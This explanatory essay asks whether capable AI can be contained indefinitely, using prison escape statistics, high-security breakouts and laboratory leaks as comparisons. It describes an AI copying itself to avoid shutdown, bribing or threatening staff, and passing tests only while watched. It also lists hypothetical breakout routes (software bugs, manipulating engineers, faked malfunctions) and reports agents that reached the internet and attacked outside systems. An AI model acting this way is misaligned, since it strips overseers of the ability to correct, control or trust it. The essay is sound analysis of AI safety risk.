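# Can capable AI systems be contained indefinitely at a fixed capability level?

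## What is the argument that capable AI cannot be contained forever?

AI containment means keeping an AI system from acting on the world except through channels that its operators allow. It is also called boxing or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses all three terms for the same thing. Researchers mostly contain AI systems to test them. A more ambitious idea is that humanity could stop at some level of AI capability and keep using systems of that level indefinitely, with every one of them contained. According to a long-standing argument, this cannot last because people escape from even the most secure prisons, an AI system would be at least as hard to hold as a person, researchers will keep increasing capability, and a single escaped system is enough to end the arrangement.

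The argument has no single author, but Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated nearly all of it in one paragraph of *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2013). Some people had suggested that developers keep dangerous AI off the internet. Muehlhauser and Bostrom replied that this would pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and that even successful confinement "may only delay AI risk", because other teams would be close behind and might take less care. They did not object to confinement as an extra precaution during development.

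Models under test are usually contained in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep their actions from affecting anything outside it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers sandboxes critical for testing agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, because the computer executes instructions that come straight from the agent. But testers cannot easily foresee which tools an agent will need, and a sandbox that runs the agent's code safely may also cut it off from the internet, so testers may learn least from the most restrictive sandbox.

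The sandbox holds a running copy of a model. The model itself consists of its weights, the numbers set during training, so someone can steal it by copying a file, which is not true of a prisoner. The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines it more loosely as "intelligence of far greater than human levels". The argument's "capable AI" is a wider and vaguer class than superintelligence, and where a given system falls in that class matters a great deal.

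### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. High-security confinement of intelligent agents sometimes fails.
2. A capable AI system is at least as hard to hold as a human being.
3. AI capability will not stay fixed, because researchers will push the frontier.
4. One uncontained system is enough to end the arrangement.

Conclusion: no one can contain capable AI indefinitely at a fixed capability level.

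The conclusion is that AI systems cannot both stay contained and stay at a fixed capability level indefinitely. This is easier to establish than it looks, because only one of the two conditions has to fail. Premise 3, on rising capability, would therefore be enough by itself. The two premises about confinement would also be enough without it, given enough time and a yearly chance of escape that does not shrink towards zero.

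Premise 4 turns the argument into one about catastrophe, which is what frightens people. Without it, someone could find an escaped system, shut it down, fix the fault and resume containment. Babcock and colleagues rely on something like premise 4 when they warn that many of the scenarios people predict allow no second chance.

Premise 1 is the easiest to drop from the argument. It uses prisons as evidence for what follows because humans are the intelligent agents with the longest record of confinement. Direct evidence about AI systems would make that comparison unnecessary, and some now exists. In 2026, several of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and attacked outside systems.

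Premise 4 can also only be about systems above some threshold of capability, since many AI systems in daily use are barely contained and civilisation carries on. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* points out that AI companies work hard to connect their products to the internet, because an AI that reads its user's email and browses the web makes more money. (The page belongs to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.) Less obviously, premise 2 needs a threshold too, since a weak system is easy to hold. Both premises grow more plausible as capability rises, so they depend on premise 3. Believing that the world could hold AI at a modest level is therefore a reason to doubt the rest of the argument too, and rejecting that belief makes the rest easy to accept.

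Containment and the fixed capability level can fail separately. If a laboratory never loses a system but trains a stronger one every few months, containment has held so far, but the capability level keeps rising and the safeguards soon have to contain systems they weren't designed for. If the world instead agrees on a capability ceiling, a limit above which nobody may build or run a system, containment still fails if someone smuggles out a model just below that limit. The harm would then depend on what many copies of that model could do and on whether anyone who obtained them could improve them.

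### Where the premises come from

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made an early version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he called confinement "intrinsically impractical." He asked readers to imagine being shut in their own house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Ten years of the captive's thought would take a little over five minutes of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that after some years of the captive's time, the captive would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

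This argument is only suggestive support for premise 2. It shows that a fast mind has an advantage no human prisoner ever had, but not that there is always a way out, and it assumes that the masters act on the advice. Vinge also doubted how much speed alone could achieve, remarking that a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years might never reach one human insight.

Vinge was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine what they produced. Vinge's second argument against this view is nearly the same as premise 3. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected this to hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom later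 added scientific curiosity to these pressures, quoting the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and argue about the consequences afterwards.

In 2010 Chalmers asked what perfect containment would require. A singularity, in this literature, is a rapid climb to superintelligence in which each generation of AI designs a cleverer one. Chalmers imagined a "leakproof" singularity, which takes place entirely inside a simulated world and lets nothing out. But people must at least look at the simulation for it to be of any use, and whatever they see affects them. They could also let the AI out. A superintelligence that could talk to them, or had merely read enough human writing to model how they think, could work out what would make them do so. A leakproof design would therefore have to keep information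 from getting in as well as out. Today's language models don't meet the first of these conditions, because they learn from enormous quantities of human text. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world almost certainly would.

However, Chalmers thought the prospects were better for systems nearer the human level, and expected at least an initial period in which people could observe such systems without giving them any control. He described containment as nearly impossible for superintelligence, so the leakproof argument would be much weaker if capability could stay fixed well below that level.

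The field still uses Bostrom's vocabulary for controlling AI. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains that capability control limits what an AI can do, while motivation selection shapes its goals. Bostrom listed four kinds of capability control: boxing, which contains the AI; incentives for it to cooperate; tripwires that shut it down when it crosses some boundary; and stunting, which deliberately limits its abilities or information. Stunting can hold a single system at a fixed level, and boxing can contain it, so the argument is against relying on capability control alone. Bostrom advised treating all such methods as temporary supplements to getting the AI's motives right. In a commentary published by IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), the legal philosopher John Danaher explains that Bostrom wants both kinds of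 control in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too powerful for anyone to constrain.

People who design AI containment do not promise that it will last forever either. Babcock and colleagues describe containment as a tool for testing AI systems while researchers develop more robust forms of safety, but "not a long-term solution". In *The AI containment problem*, one of those colleagues, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, hopes a confinement protocol will provide "a little more time" at most. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an encyclopaedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, report the general view that boxing a human-level AI is unlikely to work in the long term.

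This agreement is striking, but it rests largely on thought experiments and a few role-playing games in which one person talked another into "releasing" them. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* suggests that those games may have helped persuade early safety researchers that constraining a superintelligence was not worth pursuing, and welcomes a report by the think tank RAND that revisits the question.

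One can accept the whole argument and still think containment is very valuable. *Superintelligence 13* grants that a controlled AI may lose out to an uncontrolled one as soon as somebody is careless, but suggests that this view may be too pessimistic. A controlled system might do almost as much useful work as a free one, or might help make the world more stable before the controls fail. On premise 3, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint on capability could make a significant difference, and that more thorough success is still possible. Neither reply shows that AI can be contained indefinitely, but both question how much that matters.

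### What "a fixed level" could mean

People who propose to hold AI at one level may have any of three different things in mind.

The simplest way to fix a capability level is to stop training and keep running the same model. But the weights alone do not determine what a system can do. Vinge's captive has an ordinary human mind and differs only in speed. Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe a similar gain from numbers. If cheap computing power is plentiful by the time someone writes the software for human-level AI, copies of it could soon outnumber the human population. With the same weights, a model that has better tools, more running time or a thousand copies working alongside it can do things that a single copy in a bare sandbox cannot. A capability level is therefore only meaningful for specified tools, running time and number of copies. A freeze also binds only the developer who adopts it.

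Another possibility is to cap training computation, the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model. A cap is appealing because inspectors can count the chips and measure the electricity that large amounts of computation need. But better methods can produce the same capability with less computation, which is called algorithmic progress, so capability can keep rising under a constant cap even if everyone obeys it.

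A cap on measured ability would forbid anyone to build or run a system that scores above a set mark on agreed tests. It directly limits what people care about, but it is only as good as the tests. A score records what testers could get a model to do at the time, and someone with better tools may get more out of the same model a year later. Babcock and colleagues raise the worse possibility that an unsafe AI would have a motive to falsify the tests to look harmless. If so, the cap would work least well on unsafe systems, where it matters most.

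### How containment ends

Containment can end in five ways, and they have less in common than the word "escape" suggests.

| How it ends | What happens | Who or what brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | The system gets past its restrictions | The confined system |
| Release in error | Staff leave a connection open, or load the system onto the wrong network | The custodian, by mistake |
| Deliberate release | The developer publishes the weights or gives the system free access to the world | The custodian, on purpose |
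| Theft of the weights | An intruder or an employee copies the model and runs it elsewhere | A third party |
| An uncontained system built elsewhere | Another team reaches the same capability and does not contain it | A rival |

Nearly all the classic discussion concerns breakout. In the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom described several ways it could happen. The AI could find a software bug, trick an employee into handing over account details, turn its own circuitry into a radio, or fake a malfunction to manipulate the engineers who come to look. Bloom and Multicore add offers the AI might make to its guard, such as enormous wealth or a cure for every disease. A guard who accepts such an offer chooses to release the AI, but this still counts as a breakout because the AI caused it.

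A perfect container would prevent breakouts and perhaps some mistakes, but it wouldn't stop a developer from choosing to release the system or a competitor from building one without a container. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement focuses mostly on these last two problems. Anyone can make an AI safe by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete, but that AI would be useless, and a company that did this would leave the future to a more reckless one. Debates over whether a box could hold a superintelligence therefore settle less than participants tend to assume.

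An AI can also cause harm while containment technically holds. The same supplement gives the hypothetical example of an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, who builds the inventions it describes without fully understanding them. The AI acts on the world through her, even though every message went through a channel the operators allowed. The computer scientist Butler Lampson, who posed the confinement problem for ordinary programs in 1973, distinguished legitimate channels, such as a text terminal, from covert ones that no designer intended to carry information. Most engineering effort goes into closing covert channels. Alice is a legitimate channel, and closing it would mean giving up the reason for having the AI.

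*Why can't we just "put the AI in a box"?*, on AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, accepts that a boxed AI is safer than one that roams free but says that intelligent agents are hard to box reliably. It points out that people break out of jail and that some prisoners run drug empires from their cells. These examples cover both kinds of failure, perhaps unintentionally, since the drug lord stays confined but runs the business through other people. Neither example comes with a number, and premise 1 needs one, because an AI developer would want to know how many prisoners get out and from what kind of prison, not just that some do.

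## How often do people escape from high-security prisons?

In England and Wales, nobody escaped from inside a prison in the year to March 2026. HMPPS (2026), the government agency that runs prisons there, counted 14 escapes, all by prisoners under escort, for example in a van, at court or in hospital. Eleven prisoners escaped from private contractors, who made 589,420 escort journeys, or about one escape for every 54,000 journeys. The other three escaped from prison staff. Four of the 14 were still free 30 days later.

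Other rates in the same statistics imply a prison population of about 87,000, so roughly one prisoner in 6,000 escaped that year. Most of those prisoners live under much lighter security than the kind relevant to the argument about AI. The highest-risk prisoners are in Category A, and HMPPS counts two Category A escapes in 29 years, one in the year to March 2012 and one in the year to March 2013. In 1984 a minister told Parliament that England and Wales had about 250 high-risk prisoners (Hansard, 1984). If the number had stayed at 250, two escapes in 29 years would mean about one for every 3,600 years that prisoners spent in Category A. If there were more prisoners, the rate would be lower.

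### What changed after Whitemoor and Parkhurst

Those 29 years exclude two earlier group escapes, which makes the escape rate look lower. In September 1994, six "exceptional risk" Category A prisoners escaped from Whitemoor prison. Four months later, two more Category A prisoners and a Category B prisoner escaped from Parkhurst, and police caught all three after five days. Michael Howard, then Home Secretary, described both escapes in a statement in Hansard (1995). In total, eight Category A prisoners escaped in four months, four times as many as in the 29 years that HMPPS counts. Counting from September 1994 gives at least ten escapees in under 32 years, or about one every three years instead of one every fourteen or fifteen. Because high-security escapes are rare and often involve several people at once, the average depends heavily on the start date.

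Howard had asked a retired general, Sir John Learmont, to review security across the prison service. Learmont found that staff at Parkhurst had disregarded the service's security manual and neglected the most basic measures. The service had also failed to give the prison the technology it needed. Jack Straw, who spoke for the opposition, pointed to one example from Learmont's report, the lack of working geophones, sensors that pick up vibrations. The Parkhurst escape could not have happened with geophones in place.

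The government had already stopped exceptional-risk prisoners from having physical contact with most visitors, and it was bringing high-security prisons up to a common standard. Howard also removed the head of the prison service. Straw, who was Home Secretary by 1999, reported in Hansard (1999) that the government had accepted 118 of Learmont's 127 recommendations, at least in part. Prisons had much better physical security and a revised security manual, and staff thought about security differently. Straw rejected Learmont's most dramatic proposal, a single fortress for the most dangerous prisoners, because the existing prisons had improved so much.

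Escapes from all prisons and escorts fell from 131 in 1996-97 to 77 in 2000-01, 28 in 2005-06 and 12 in 2010-11, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public protection* (2025). Since then the total has varied between 5 and 18 a year, with no further decline. The reforms probably caused much of the fall, but the timing doesn't prove it. A letter to the Home Office in The Independent, written three days before Howard's statement, already mentioned a reduced number of escapes. Its writer conceded that this figure did not reflect the significance of Whitemoor and Parkhurst. Total escapes can therefore fall even when the prisoners it is most important to hold get out.

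### Escapes in the United States

*Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States* (Culp, 2005) estimated from national surveys that about 1.4% of American prisoners escaped each year between 1988 and 1998, and about 3% at some point in their sentence. The annual figure is almost ninety times the recent rate in England and Wales, but 88.5% of the American escapes were from minimum-security facilities, where prisoners may be able to just walk away. HMPPS counts such cases separately from escapes. In the year to March 2026, 78 prisoners absconded from open prisons and 51 failed to return from temporary release. Adding them to the 14 escapes still gives only about a ninth of Culp's annual rate, though Culp's data are decades older and the American rate was already falling.

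Escapes from prisons above minimum security came to about 0.16% of all American prisoners a year, or one in 600. This figure combines medium and maximum security, so it probably overstates how often people escape from the most secure prisons.

KRDO, a Colorado television station, reported that no central body collects data on American prison escapes, so there is no complete count. The available totals depend mostly on what officials call an escape. The federal figure for 2013 was 2,001, but CBS News' *Good Question* explains that this includes people who failed to turn up. CBS News' *Prison escapes in America* found just over 1,100 escapes in five years in data from 26 states. Montana accounted for 381 of these, all but three of them from unsecured facilities such as halfway houses. Pennsylvania's state prisons had two escapes in 25 years, according to WHYY's *Jailbreaks in Pennsylvania are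 not as common as recent events imply*.

Most people who escape don't stay free for long. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the criminologist Jeff Mellow and his co-authors gathered data on 611 people who escaped from 398 American prisons and jails in 2009. Peterson (2024) analysed 610 escapees in *Catch 'em if you can* and found that the authorities recaptured more than 91% within a year. Very few stayed free for more than a few days. The true recapture rate may be higher, because the researchers relied on public sources and the press rarely hears about escapees the police catch quickly.

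People who walked away from unsecured facilities were less likely to be caught than people who broke out of secure ones. Mellow told WITF (2023) that the authorities may not raise a wide alert for someone with a few weeks left to serve. He put the recapture rate at 92% to 95% overall, and higher for medium and maximum security. So recapture seems to depend partly on how hard the authorities search, and they search hardest for dangerous prisoners. It also depends on what help an escapee has outside, which is why some of the best-known escapees stayed free for years.

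### What failed at the Maze, in Mexico and at Clinton

On 25 September 1983, 38 prisoners broke out of one block of the Maze, a prison in Northern Ireland that held the largest concentration of terrorists in Western Europe. The block held only members of the Provisional IRA, the main republican paramilitary group. Hennessy (1984), the chief inspector of prisons, found in *Report of Inquiry into the Security Arrangements at HM Prison, Maze* that the prisoners had obtained five guns from the IRA outside, but he could not establish how the guns got in. Prisoners who worked as orderlies and moved about freely used the guns to seize the block in about twenty minutes, before anyone could raise the alarm.

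They hid in the lorry that delivered the food, and staff at two gates let it through without a search. At the main gate the plan began to fail, because officers kept arriving for duty and fought back. One of them pressed an alarm button. Control room staff called to check, and a senior officer held at gunpoint told them it was an accident. When a soldier in a watchtower reported fighting, they passed on the same explanation. They raised the alarm seven minutes after the button was pressed, just too late to stop the escape. Thirty-five prisoners got past the perimeter, and 19 were still free when Hennessy reported in January 1984. One officer, James Ferris, died after a prisoner stabbed him.

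Hennessy thought the physical security was generally good, except at the communications room in the block and the main gate. In January 1982, officials had received proposals to fix the gate but had not given them priority. Since the walls were mostly sound, the prisoners deliberately conditioned the staff to be less alert. Hennessy did not find that any officer had taken part in the plot, although he couldn't rule out collusion. The minister admitted in Hansard that someone had smuggled weapons into a prison in Northern Ireland at least once more after the escape.

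Corrupt staff played a much clearer part in the first escape of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the leader of Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel. He escaped in 2001 from Puente Grande, one of the country's two most secure prisons. Accounts of his method differ, with many saying he left in a laundry cart, but courts convicted guards of helping him, according to the Associated Press story in WBUR's *Mexico* (2015). He stayed free for 13 years and built a fortune of more than a billion dollars. Dámaso López, a former security chief at the prison who later became a leader of the cartel, testified that Guzmán's wife had asked him to help with yet another escape, Mexico News Daily reported.

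After Guzmán's recapture in 2014, Mexico's attorney general said the risk of a second escape "does not exist". In July 2015 Guzmán left Altiplano, the most secure federal prison, through a tunnel 1.5 kilometres long. The tunnel had lighting, ventilation and a motorcycle on rails, and ran from a half-built house in a field to a hole half a metre wide near the shower in his cell. A neighbour had seen a couple start building on the property about a year earlier. Microphones in the cell picked up hammering minutes before Guzmán vanished, yet guards took almost 40 minutes to go in, according to EnSegundos' *Directivos de penal facilitaron fuga del Chapo Guzmán* (2015).

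It is harder to say how much of this was bribery and how much was negligence. El Universal (2015) reported that Mexico issued arrest warrants for 23 former officials, guards and police officers, and held ten civilians. The officials included nine people who watched the prison's monitors. The accusations covered both helping with the escape and failing to prevent it. The four workers in Breslow (2015), *Four Mexican Prison Workers Charged in the Escape of “El Chapo”*, were charged with not sounding the alarm once Guzmán had gone. A judge later acquitted the former head of the federal prisons, according to El Universal. Guzmán certainly had outside help, because other people dug the tunnel for him.

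A month before Guzmán's second escape, two convicted murderers, David Sweat and Richard Matt, cut through the back walls of their cells at Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in New York State. They had very little outside help. *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* (Courthouse News, 2016) reports that Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who ran a tailor shop in the prison, smuggled in hacksaw blades inside frozen hamburger meat. A guard also provided tools (WTSP, 2016). Officers at the front gate did not search employees' bags.

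Sweat worked in the tunnels under the prison on about 85 nights. The state's inspector general concluded that guards should have made more than 400 checks in that time, and that a single proper one would have stopped him. WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016) reports that one documented search of Matt's tiny cell missed a hole about 47 centimetres wide in the rear wall. Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-Profile Escape* reports that the two men chose a night when the guard on duty was one who did not make late checks.

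All 400 checks failed because guards routinely skipped their rounds. If each check had instead had an independent 1% chance of being done properly, the chance of all 400 failing would have been under 2%. Similarly, staff at gate after gate at the Maze had stopped searching vehicles they recognised.

| Escape | Insider help | Outside help | Physical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Maze, 1983 | None proven, but staff were complacent | The IRA supplied five guns | Main gate and communications room |
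| Puente Grande, 2001 | Guards helped and were convicted | Unclear | Unclear, since accounts differ |
| Altiplano, 2015 | Staff faced charges, some only for inaction | A crew dug a 1.5 km tunnel | A cell floor that people could dig through |
| Clinton, 2015 | A civilian worker and a guard supplied tools | Little or none | Cell walls that hand tools could cut |

In each of these escapes, somebody on the staff helped, looked away or had stopped checking. Hennessy wrote that "no prison is ever more secure than the weakest member of its staff". Weak walls also contributed to at least three of the escapes, but they don't fully explain any of them.

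Prisons also vary widely in how they respond to escapes. Within about a year of the Whitemoor escape, Learmont and a colleague returned and found "a sea change for the better" (Hansard, 1995). At Clinton, another improper relationship between a civilian worker and a prisoner began within two years of the escape, according to BTPM (2018).

### What near-total isolation costs

Guzmán is now in ADX Florence, a federal prison in Colorado. It is the strongest counterexample to the claim that people always get out. Nobody has escaped from it since it opened in 1994, according to Corrections1's *5 things to know about ADX Florence*.

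ADX's record of some thirty years without an escape is weaker evidence than it sounds. Clinton had gone 150 years without an escape before 2015, according to Courthouse News, even though its staff had been skipping checks for some of that time. ADX also has only 490 beds, so its record covers at most about 15,000 prisoner-years. A prison where one in 15,000 prisoners escaped each year on average would have a fair chance of the same record.

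But there is good reason to think that ADX is unusually secure rather than lucky, because it removes almost everything that the other escapes depended on. The Maze prisoners used their jobs as orderlies, and Sweat and Matt used a workshop where they got to know a member of staff. ADX prisoners have little direct contact with staff and none with one another.

This level of security is very hard on prisoners. They spend 23 hours a day alone in a concrete cell of 7 by 12 feet, according to A&E Crime + Investigation's *Inside ADX Florence, the Highest Security Federal Prison in the United States* (2025). Robert Hood, a former warden, called the place "a tomb". Meals come through a slot in the door. Those who behave well get an hour of exercise a day, also alone, and one 15-minute phone call a month. Prisoners can read or watch a small television, and a teacher or chaplain occasionally visits,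 but they have almost nothing useful to do and no group activities. Some have responded with hunger strikes, self-mutilation and suicide.

Hennessy had reached much the same view after the Maze escape, writing that nobody could guarantee absolute security without "inhumane and unacceptable methods". Ordinary prisons accept some risk of escape so that prisoners can work, learn and see their families. How far the same trade-off applies to AI depends on how much an AI system resembles a prisoner.

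### Releases in error

Stronger walls and stricter isolation don't stop staff from releasing prisoners by mistake. HMPPS counted 192 prisoners released this way in England and Wales in the year to March 2026, almost 14 times the number who escaped. Escapees, absconders and people who failed to return from temporary release together numbered only 143. The mistaken releases happened because staff had, for example, misplaced a warrant, miscalculated a sentence or failed to act on a notice recalling someone to prison.

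HMPPS counts a case as a release in error only if nobody, including the prisoner, deliberately helped cause it, so a prisoner who walks out under another man's name is counted as having escaped. The number of releases in error also excludes mistakes that began with a court's paperwork, and it tends to rise as prisons discover more cases, which is how the previous year's total went from 258 to 312. An independent review by Dame Lynne Owens found that officials have only a limited understanding of the true risk.

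Prisons release people every day, so staff have far more chances to free someone by mistake than prisoners have to break out. These figures cover the whole prison system, and most prisoners are not in Category A, so they don't show how often staff accidentally free the most dangerous ones. Across the system, however, accidental releases are more common than breakouts, and a custodian who worries only about breakouts will overlook them.

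Premise 1, that high-security confinement sometimes fails, is true. Escapes from top-security prisons are rare per prisoner, so the more popular claim that people easily get out of even the best prisons is wrong. Across a whole prison system, some prisoners do escape, and more people get out through custodians' mistakes than through breakouts.

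## Is an AI system like a prisoner, or more like a virus in a laboratory?

Most prisoners stay in prison, so the comparison with prisons can also support optimism about containing AI. In *Open Thread, August 2010* (2010), a general discussion page on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter called WrongBot wrote that testing an AI without knowing whether it was friendly amounted to suicide. Another commenter, timtyler, replied that prisons restrain intelligent agents all the time, even though the prisoners often outnumber the guards and may be cleverer. timtyler added that a cage need not be intelligent, that the guards could be machines, and that engineers could test an AI in parts, on a small scale or in a virtual environment before relying on it.

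WrongBot answered that the right comparison was with the first prison, and asked how effective that had been. Modern prisons are secure partly because of lessons learned from earlier failures. Escapes in England and Wales fell sharply after officials studied what had gone wrong at Whitemoor and Parkhurst. AI containment can improve in the same way only if people survive its early failures. JGWeissman, in the same thread, thought people would get no chance to patch the first AI with general abilities. A commenter called rwallace replied that real technology arrives slowly, and that people would build intelligent machines by patching them. Events so far have supported rwallace's view. AI companies have corrected one generation of models after another, and people could still fix the faults after the escapes of 2026, but those systems were not superintelligent.

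WrongBot's question matters much less if capability stays fixed. A company that trains a stronger model every few months is always running something like a first prison, because nobody has contained that model before. If it kept the same model for thirty years, it would have decades of experience containing it.

In another reply, timtyler said that powerful AI systems could guard other powerful AI systems. The guards at Clinton skipped 400 checks, which machine guards would not have done. But a program that overlooks something once will probably overlook it every time, so machine guards can all fail together. And if a capability ceiling applies to everyone, the guards can't be more capable than the system they guard, though they can outnumber it.

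Vladimir_Nesov thought a stronger argument than sudden escape was that a captive AI has a reason to behave as its keepers expect for as long as they control it, so "It'll try its best to pass all tests." If so, good behaviour in captivity is poor evidence of what the system would do outside. In response, timtyler asked whether designers could make the AI permanently certain that it was being evaluated. That would be very useful if it worked, but the AI would have to ignore any evidence to the contrary, which might make it worse at its job.

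### Power through people outside

People who first hear about AI risk often ask how software trapped inside a computer could do so much damage. Chris Said's *The El Chapo model of AI containment* (2023) answers that gang leaders have run their empires from prison. Lucky Luciano controlled New York's harbour from his cell. Guzmán, known as El Chapo, led his cartel through surrogates, bribed nearly everyone in the prison and ordered the murder of a guard who got in his way. An AI could also gain power without leaving its computer, if people outside acted on its behalf.

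Said borrows a scenario from the writer Holden Karnofsky in which companies find that their share prices rise as they hand more decisions to AI, so they let it manage their finances and sometimes help with physical security. One company's AI wants to protect itself from shutdown by making a copy. It bribes or threatens an employee into helping, then uses its first few loyalists to recruit more. Said does not know how likely this is, but thinks the case of El Chapo proves such things are possible.

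El Chapo's example shows only what a captive who already has an organisation can do. He went to prison with money, a reputation for violence and a cartel that obeyed him, and a newly trained AI has none of these. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI gets its power from its owners, who put it in charge of bank accounts and security. The comparison is therefore persuasive for AI systems that companies have put to work, but much less so for a model in a sandbox. An AI might not need bribes or threats, though, because employees who found its advice profitable would follow it anyway.

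Said also argues that AI companies control access much less strictly than Guzmán's Mexican prison did. Guzmán could speak to only a few people outside, but anyone on the internet can start a conversation with a commercial AI. Prisoners could not read the internet, whereas AI models have read most of it and can search it. There was only one Guzmán, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, modify it and run it anonymously. Said asks why a powerful AI that might have harmful aims should face weaker security than Guzmán does now at ADX Florence.

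An AI kept under the conditions at ADX would probably be of little use to anyone. ADX works by cutting prisoners off from almost all human contact, and AI companies sell contact with their systems.

### What makes an AI system harder or easier to hold

An escaped prisoner leaves an empty cell, but when someone copies a model, the original keeps running, so its operators may not notice. The escape is also much harder to undo. The police catch most escaped prisoners, but people who seize a stolen copy of a model can't be sure it was the only one.

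A model can also run as thousands of instances at once, each with its own task and its own chance of finding a gap. These chances are not independent, because the instances share the same weights. A barrier that stops one instance will probably stop most of the others, but if one finds a way through, the rest can probably use it too. Speed makes this worse, because software can do a great deal before the guards react. At the Maze, a seven-minute delay in raising the alarm was just long enough to let the prisoners out.

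Another difference is that courts send people to high-security prisons largely to keep them away from everyone else, while developers build AI systems in order to use them, so every restriction has a downside for the developer. Selling the outside world access to its model is an AI company's ordinary business, whereas a prison guard who sells a prisoner access to the outside world commits a crime. This difference may matter more than copying or speed, because it affects how strictly anyone is willing to confine the system.

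AI developers have powers that no prison governor has. They can stop a model for a night or a year, and it can't plan in the meantime. They can also restore it to an earlier state. When David Sweat worked in the tunnels under Clinton Correctional Facility, he could continue each night from where he had stopped. A model can't do this, or slowly befriend a guard, unless it has some form of memory that lasts between sessions. But developers often give agents such a memory because it makes them more useful.

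Developers can also put a model in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail at a time and offer it fake chances to escape. If Vladimir_Nesov is right, a model that recognises these tests will pass them whatever it would do outside. Researchers can partly get round this by examining the model's internal computations as well as its behaviour, but so far they can interpret only part of what they find.

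Lacking a body makes an AI easier to contain than a prisoner in some ways and harder in others. It can't climb a wall or hold an officer at gunpoint, and if it escapes, it still needs suitable computers to run on. But it doesn't have to physically pass a gate to escape, and the police can't identify it by its appearance.

Fixing the capability level changes some of these features more than others:

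| Feature of AI systems | What happens if capability is fixed |
|---|---|
| People can copy them | No improvement, and more people can run a stolen copy as computers get cheaper |
| They run fast and in many instances | This stops growing only if the limit covers running time and number of copies |
| Their custodians want to use them and sell access | The pressure remains, and may grow if companies can no longer compete by building better models |
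| Operators can pause and restore them | No change |
| Researchers can test and inspect them | This gets easier, because researchers keep studying the same model |
| They need computers outside the container | This protects less over time, as suitable computers become common |
| They need not want to leave | Frozen weights prevent change through training, but new instructions and memories can still affect behaviour |

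Even a well-defined capability limit works only while the system is contained. Operators can restrict the tools, running time and number of copies of a system under their control. Whoever runs an escaped copy can ignore these restrictions, so a system could become more capable just by escaping.

Premise 2 of the argument was that a capable AI is at least as hard to contain as a human being. This seems right for a system that many people use every day and whose weights are stored on many computers. It is much less obvious for a system that runs in a sandbox for an hour at a time, keeps no memory between runs and interacts only with its testers. The same model could be used in either way, so whether premise 2 is true depends on how people use an AI as well as on how capable it is.

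### Would an AI want to leave?

People usually dislike prison from the day they arrive because they miss their families, are bored and have plans of their own. Training does not necessarily give an AI any of these reasons to leave.

Some researchers nevertheless expect training to produce dangerous aims. Scott Alexander's *Practically a Book Review* discusses a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who both accepted that AI systems would probably malfunction catastrophically unless someone specifically programmed them not to. Alexander thinks this view comes from a deep suspicion of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. A chess program learns to increase a number that goes up whenever it wins. Alexander compares this with how evolution shaped humans. The comparison is worrying because evolution selected people for having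 children, and people still invented contraception. An AI system can likewise do very well in training and end up with aims its designers never intended.

An AI system might have a reason to escape even if it did not value freedom for its own sake. Almost any aim, including a harmless-sounding one, is easier for a system to achieve with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off. An agent with no lasting aim might also escape because the container kept it from finishing a task, or a person might tell it to escape.

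These motives call for different precautions. An agent that leaves to finish a task may stay if its instructions clearly forbid leaving, but an agent with aims of its own may not. If a person told the system to leave, the developer needs to control who can give it instructions, even if the system itself behaves well.

If a model really isn't disposed to escape, freezing its weights helps considerably. Further training can't give it new aims, and developers could spend decades watching how it behaves. However, they would need it to behave well in nearly every situation. If one conversation in ten million leads a model to try to get out, a model that has ten million conversations a day will try about once a day. Most of those attempts might be feeble, but guards would have to stop every one.

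Motive therefore matters a lot for breakouts, but it doesn't settle whether containment will last, because viruses have no motives and still get out of laboratories.

### Escapes from laboratories

A virus resembles an AI model in some ways that a prisoner doesn't. A tiny amount that escapes can multiply while the original sample stays in the freezer, and nobody can retrieve all the copies. Scientists also keep viruses to work with them, which requires opening the freezer.

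Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched scientific journals, databases and media reports for accidents. They found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died. One type of salmonella caused half of these infections, including an outbreak of 109 cases linked to American teaching and clinical laboratories. Pathogens in the highest risk group caused only three, so the total is weak evidence about the most secure laboratories. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that there may be so few because rules are stricter and fewer people handle such pathogens.

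They also found 16 accidental escapes, which are more relevant to AI. In 12 of them, the pathogen got past the laboratory's outer barrier. They attribute ten of the 16 to procedural errors and only one to an engineering failure, and give no cause for the other five.

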